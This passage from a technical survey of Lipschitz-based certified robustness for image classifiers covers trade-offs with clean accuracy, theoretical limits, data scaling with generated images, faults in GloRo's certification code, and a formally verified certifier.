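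Developers also tune their networks for particular radii. Brau and colleagues explain that raising the temperature, which divides the scores before the loss is calculated, improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy. AOL shows the same trade-off. It has the lowest clean accuracy in the first CIFAR-10 table but the highest certified accuracy at 108/255. On the full ImageNet collection, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for two radii. The billion-parameter LipNeXt had 55.9% clean accuracy when tuned for a radius of 36/255 and 40.2% when tuned for a radius of 1. Comparing two methods at a single radius may therefore show only which one was tuned for that radius.

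Differences in training data can reverse the ranking of two networks. LiResNet trained with generated images certifies 78.1% on CIFAR-10 at 36/255, while the larger LipNeXt trained without them certifies 73.2%. When both networks are trained on the same kind of data, LipNeXt leads by 3.4 points without generated images and 1.1 points with them.

CRM reaches 64.2% with 0.7 million parameters and SLL reaches 64.8% with 236 million, so these results also don't show which method would do better at equal size. CRM might improve with more parameters, but its bound would take longer to compute and could get looser if the network became deeper.

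Some differences in certified accuracy are too small to mean much. With 10,000 test images, a certified accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about half a percentage point. Testing two networks on the same images cancels part of this error, but results also vary between training runs. In LipNeXt, MaxMin and an activation that takes the absolute value of half the channels can represent the same functions, yet the certified accuracy of the resulting networks differs by 0.2 points at 36/255 on CIFAR-10.

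Brau and colleagues decline to rank the constructions by performance, because the best choice depends on the available memory and computing power, the architecture and the target radius. Comparisons that hold most of these factors fixed show smaller differences than the published records do. In the comparison of seven layer types described earlier, for example, the best and worst were only 1.9 points apart on CIFAR-10 at 36/255.

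## What the guarantees cost and how they can fail

Certified networks misclassify more unperturbed images than ordinary networks do. For example, when Fazlyab and colleagues trained their small CIFAR-10 network with CRM, it lost almost 13 percentage points of clean accuracy. Either the limit on the Lipschitz constant rules out accurate classifiers, or training fails to find the accurate classifiers within that limit.

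### Whether a small Lipschitz constant rules out accuracy

*Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) proves a limit on what ReLU networks with a small product bound can fit. Along any straight line through the input space, the sizes of all the changes in the output's slope, plus the absolute slopes at the two far ends, add up to at most 2k, where k is the l-infinity product bound. Researchers often cite the paper for the broader view that a small Lipschitz constant itself limits what a network can fit, which the theorem does not establish.

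The slope of |x| changes by 2 at zero and has absolute value 1 at each end, so the total is 4. The product bound for any ReLU network that computes |x| is therefore at least 2, although the function's true constant is 1. Each further bend raises this minimum. For a zigzag with ten corners, whose slope alternates between 1 and −1, the total is 22 and the bound is at least 11, although the true constant is still 1.

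Huster and colleagues extend the limit to the l2 norm in one sentence, using the inequality ‖W‖₂ ≤ ‖W‖∞. This inequality is false when W is a column of two ones, since ‖W‖₂ is then √2 and ‖W‖∞ is 1. For networks with one hidden layer, the l2 version still follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

In experiments on MNIST, strengthening the penalty on the product bound enlarged the certified radii at first, but after a point it only lowered accuracy. The same happened on the training images, so the networks were underfitting. It worked better to penalise a tighter bound, which treats both layers of a two-layer network together and gives the correct constant for |x|. The function learned with this penalty had more slope changes than the theorem allows for a product bound of the same size.

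The same paper also proves that a function can have a small true Lipschitz constant and still classify a given set of images perfectly. If any two images with different labels are more than c apart, the function can have a cone of height 1 at each image of one class and a cone of depth 1 at each image of the other, with every cone reaching zero at a distance of c/2. This function has Lipschitz constant 2/c and gives the right label everywhere within c/2 of each image. Huster and colleagues found that 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class in l2 distance. A classifier could therefore be robust on those images at a radius of 2.29, about 16 times the usual radius.

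Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion for the l-infinity norm in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. The closest pair of differently labelled training images is 0.737 apart on MNIST and 0.212 apart on CIFAR-10. Both gaps are more than twice the radius r they consider, which is 0.1 for MNIST and 0.031 (8/255) for CIFAR-10. Their classifier scores each class by the image's distance from that class, divided by r, and picks the class with the lowest score. If the classes are at least 2r apart, the right class scores 0 and every other class scores at least 2. Moving the image by less than r changes each score by less than 1, so the right class still has the lowest score. They did not measure the separation of Tiny ImageNet.

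### The scale of the loss

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) note in *Pay attention to your loss* that dividing all of a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant produces a 1-Lipschitz function with the same predictions and decision boundary. The Lipschitz limit therefore restricts how steeply the scores change, but the boundary can still have any shape. They also prove that if two classes are separated by some minimum distance, a 1-Lipschitz network exists that classifies both without error.

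They attribute much of the poor accuracy of 1-Lipschitz networks to the loss. For two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1, the cross-entropy is

−log σ(y · τ · f(x)),

where σ is the sigmoid function and τ is a scaling factor, usually left at 1. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the score of an image at distance 0.5 from the boundary is at most 0.5. With τ = 1, its predicted probability is then at most 0.62, and the loss keeps pushing for a larger margin.

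This push competes with correcting errors. At τ = 1, the loss gradient with respect to the score has size 0.38 for a correctly classified image with a score of 0.5, and 0.52 for a misclassified image with a score of −0.1. At τ = 20, the sizes are 0.0009 and 17.6, so training concentrates almost entirely on the misclassified image. In a toy problem where each class had a large and a small cluster, Béthune and colleagues found that a low τ led the network to ignore the small clusters as if they were noise.

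A small 1-Lipschitz network trained with a suitable loss reached 88.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Another fitted randomly assigned labels on 99.96% of the CIFAR-100 training images, which shows that 1-Lipschitz networks can represent very complicated decision boundaries.

Raising τ has the same effect as lowering the temperature described earlier, so it also makes the certified radii smaller. As τ approaches zero, training instead maximises the average certified radius, counting the radius as negative for misclassified images. Béthune and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier can be wrong almost half the time, even if the two classes don't overlap.

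### Why unseen images are harder

These existence proofs assume that we already know which images belong to each class. Huster and colleagues expect their own construction to generalise poorly, and Yang and colleagues point out that distances within a dataset don't prove that the classes are separated in general. A network that fits random labels has learned nothing that helps it classify a new image.

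Béthune and colleagues prove that, for 1-Lipschitz functions, the lowest achievable training loss approaches the lowest achievable expected loss on new images as the training set grows. They also bound the VC dimension of 1-Lipschitz classifiers that must keep a minimum margin. The VC dimension measures the complexity of a set of classifiers and determines how many examples guarantee a low test error. Their bound doesn't depend on network size but grows exponentially with the number of input values. For CIFAR-10 at the usual radius, even their lower bound on the VC dimension has thousands of digits, so the theory gives no useful guarantee for a training set of 50,000 images.

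A robust classifier can exist and still be impossible to learn from a realistic amount of data. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, prove this with an artificial problem:

- Each input has d numbers, and the first d − 1 are each 1 or −1.
- An unknown rule assigns a label, 1 or −1, to every combination of these numbers.
- The last number is the label multiplied by a tiny constant.

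A classifier that reads the sign of the last number is always right on unperturbed inputs, but an attacker can set that number to zero with a tiny perturbation. A robust classifier therefore has to use the rule that assigns a label to each combination of the other numbers. The rule can be anything, so the label of one combination gives no information about the others. For 50,000 training examples, the proof uses d = 23, which allows about 4.2 million combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them, and the classifier can only guess the rest. Averaged over all possible rules, its robust accuracy is below 51%. A classifier given the rule could round the first 22 numbers to 1 or −1 and apply it, and would be right under any perturbation shorter than 1.

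*Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) describes a milder case, in which a straight boundary can separate two classes. At the largest possible radius, only one straight boundary is robust, and finding it requires examples near the facing edges of both classes. The number of examples needed depends on the dimension of the data. An accurate boundary is much easier to find because there are many of them.

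CIFAR-10 has some of the same structure. Prach and Lampert split the images into 3,072 perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the images vary along them. After they removed the first 512 directions, only about 2% of the variance remained, but an ordinary network still reached about 85% test accuracy. With only the last 1,024 directions, an ordinary network reached about 39%, although they contain 0.02% of the variance, too little to classify even the training images robustly. The first 16 directions contain 72% of the variance but gave only about 43%. Ordinary networks can therefore use faint patterns that a small perturbation would erase. A robust network cannot use these patterns, which probably explains part of its lower clean accuracy.

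Prach and Lampert also trained 1-Lipschitz networks for 3,000 passes through CIFAR-10 without data augmentation. One of them certified almost every training image at a radius of 1, seven times the usual radius, but did much worse on test images. Limiting the Lipschitz constant therefore doesn't prevent a network from fitting this training set robustly. In a separate experiment, one of their 1-Lipschitz architectures reached either 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy, depending on the loss.

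In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) argue instead that Lipschitz-based networks tend to underfit, and note that LiResNet could not overfit the CIFAR-10 training images even with more than a dozen blocks. Differences in training length may explain much of the disagreement, since Prach and Lampert observed that robust overfitting takes very many passes over the training data. They also expect larger networks to help once there is much more data.

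Adversarially trained networks, which have no certificates, show a similar gap between training and test images. Yang and colleagues measured about 93% PGD accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images and 43.5% on the test images. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, narrowed the gap. When combined with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, dropout raised PGD accuracy on the test images from 48.6% to 52.3%.

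### How much more data helps

To measure the effect of dataset size, Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10. They gave smaller subsets proportionally more passes, so total computation stayed the same. Each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by about five percentage points. More computation on the same images helped much less, and its benefit levelled off.

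At that rate, raising certified accuracy from 61.7% to 90% would take between five and six doublings, or about 2.5 million images. The true number is probably higher, because gains shrink as accuracy approaches its maximum, as Prach and Lampert saw on MNIST.

Millions of labelled CIFAR-10 photographs don't exist, so researchers generate images with diffusion models. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) tested sets of one, five and ten million generated images. A network of LOT layers trained with such images reached 69.05% certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set at an l2 radius of 36/255, about four points above the best earlier result. For SortNet at an l-infinity radius of 8/255, the gain was only 1.4 points, to 41.78%. On CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many images per class, SortNet's certified accuracy rose from 9.2% to 17.3%.

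Generated images also changed which training settings worked best. Removing dropout from SortNet lowered certified accuracy from 39.72% to 37.44% with the original images but raised it from 41.32% to 41.78% with generated ones. This suggests that the additional images were already preventing overfitting.

Prach and Lampert report that their trend continues with generated images, but larger networks have gained less than five points per doubling of the training data. The generated images for BRONet amount to more than six doublings of CIFAR-10, but its certified accuracy at radius 36/255 rose by only 7.7 points. Part of the shortfall may be because gains shrink as accuracy rises, and BRONet's certified accuracy was already high.

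These results may also depend on data from outside the benchmark. Hu and colleagues trained their diffusion model only on the benchmark's 50,000 training images, but they then used a classifier pretrained on 940 million other images to discard the lowest-rated fifth of the generated images. A network trained on the remaining images therefore benefits indirectly from the classifier's pretraining data.

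Closing the gap with generated data may take too much computation. Brau and colleagues cite work on uncertified robustness in which a model trained on 300 million generated images reached 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, with training that used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. According to the scaling law fitted in that work, accuracy under attack can reach at most about 90%, and reaching that would take around 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many.

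### When the computed constant is too small

Errors in computing a certificate can invalidate it. For example, power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping it early makes the certified radii too large.

For example, diag(3, 2.9) has spectral norm 3. Starting from two equal coordinates, one round of power iteration gives 2.954, which is 1.5% too low. In a network with ten such layers, the product is 14% too low and every certified radius is 17% too large. An image with a reported radius of 0.141 would have a proven radius of only 0.121. Convergence is slow here because the two singular values are close together, as they often are in networks trained for certification. An unlucky start can be worse. For diag(3, 0.5), a starting vector of (0, 1) gives 0.5 no matter how many rounds follow.

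Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm from above. It replaces a matrix M with MᵀM, which squares every singular value, and repeats this n times. It then computes the Frobenius norm of the result (the square root of the sum of all squared entries) and takes its 2ⁿ-th root. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so this gives an upper bound after any number of rounds. Repeated squaring makes the largest singular value dominate the sum, which tightens the bound. For diag(3, 2.9), the bound is 4.17 at the start, 3.51 after one round, 3.22 after two and 3.005 after five.

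Each round multiplies whole matrices, which takes much more computation than passing a vector through the layer. The usual solution is to use power iteration during training and compute a sound bound once at the end.

Rounding can also make a bound invalid, because a computer stores most numbers only approximately. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, avoid this by calculating with exact fractions. The fractions would soon become unmanageably long, so their program truncates the matrix entries to 16 decimal places after each round of Gram iteration and adds a bound on the norm of the discarded part to the result. For square roots, it uses an iterative method whose estimates are always too high. For √2, the successive estimates are 2, 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.41422, while the true value is 1.41421.

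### Faults in GloRo's reference code

Tobler and colleagues found three ways to make the published GloRo code issue false certificates.

The first comes from a safeguard against division by zero. After each round of power iteration, the code divides the vector by its length plus 10⁻⁹ instead of by its length alone. This makes no difference when a layer's weights are of normal size. If a layer's only weight is 10⁻⁵, however, one round leaves a vector of length 10⁻¹⁰, and the division brings its length to 0.09 instead of 1. The vector shrinks further with every round, and the code computes a Lipschitz constant of 9.43 × 10⁻⁶, below the true value of 10⁻⁵.

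To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST classifier with 98.45% clean accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. These changes cancel out, so the true Lipschitz constant stays essentially the same, but the code's estimate becomes far too small. The code reported 98.42% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.58. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 certified images out of the 10,000 in the test set, so the network's true robust accuracy is at most about 13%. Anyone who publishes a network could use this trick to make it look robust. A reader who knew the benchmark might have been suspicious, because genuine Lipschitz certificates reach only about 63% certified accuracy at this radius.

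The second fault is that, when the code computes the score of the "not certified" class, it leaves out every class tied with the predicted one instead of only the predicted class. If all the scores are equal, no other classes remain and the code certifies the image at any radius. Such an image lies exactly on a decision boundary, so its true radius is zero. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input with equal scores, and this search succeeded on networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format as MNIST.

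The third fault is a rounding error. With weights of about 10⁻³⁸, close to the smallest that 32-bit numbers can represent at full precision, the code computes a Lipschitz constant of zero and certifies everything.

### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check mathematical proofs about the code. They proved that whenever the program certifies an output, no perturbation within the stated l2 radius changes the prediction. The proof assumes a few standard facts of linear algebra, such as the inequality between the spectral and Frobenius norms. They compared the program with GloRo's code on networks trained with GloRo.

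| Dataset | l2 radius | Clean | Certified, verified program | Certified, GloRo code | Time to compute the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.40% | 95.41% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.54% | 79.57% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 35.95% | 36.17% | 19 hours |

The two programs give almost the same results, so underestimated norms can account for at most 0.22 percentage points of certified accuracy on these networks. The faults matter mainly when someone has chosen the weights or inputs to exploit them. Once the bounds are available, the verified program takes about 8 milliseconds per image.

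The method works only for fully connected ReLU networks without biases, which explains the low clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas real networks round at every layer. Rounding could make the computed margin slightly larger than the exact one, and the proof doesn't cover this error.

The networks with the best benchmark results have no such verified certifier. Brau and colleagues note that LipNeXt uses reduced precision, which makes its Lipschitz constant depend on the arithmetic of the whole training process. Checking only the final certification step would therefore not be enough.

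### Changes outside the norm ball

Even a perfectly computed certificate covers only perturbations within its norm ball, the set of all changes no larger than the certified radius. Many harmless-looking changes lie far outside that ball.

Brightening every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by one step out of 255 gives a perturbation of l2 length 0.217, which exceeds the usual radius of 0.141. An l-infinity certificate at 8/255 covers this change, but not a 10% brightening, which is about 25 steps.

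A 5 × 5 patch covers 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image. If it changes each value it covers by half the full range, the perturbation has an l2 length of 4.3, about 31 times the usual radius. Its l-infinity size is 0.5, or 16 times 8/255.

If a "1" is drawn as a vertical line 20 pixels high and one pixel wide, rotating it by 15 degrees moves about 12 of its pixels sideways by more than their own width, so about 24 pixels switch between black and white. The l2 length of this change is about 4.9, three times the usual MNIST radius.

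A larger ball would not solve the problem for rotations. A ball that contains the rotated "1" would need a radius of 4.9, and an accurate classifier could be robust at that radius on the whole dataset only if differently labelled digits were more than 9.8 apart. But Huster and colleagues found that one MNIST image in twenty has a differently labelled neighbour within about 4.1.

Yang and colleagues warn that norm-bounded perturbations are only a small part of the possible attacks, and that focusing on tidy benchmarks may create a false sense of security. They give self-driving cars as an example of a use that needs much broader robustness.

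The Lipschitz argument works for any measure of distance if one can bound each layer's constant in that measure. Brau and colleagues describe a language classifier whose certificates use the Levenshtein distance, which counts insertions, deletions and substitutions. One forward pass gives the number of these edits that provably cannot change the prediction.
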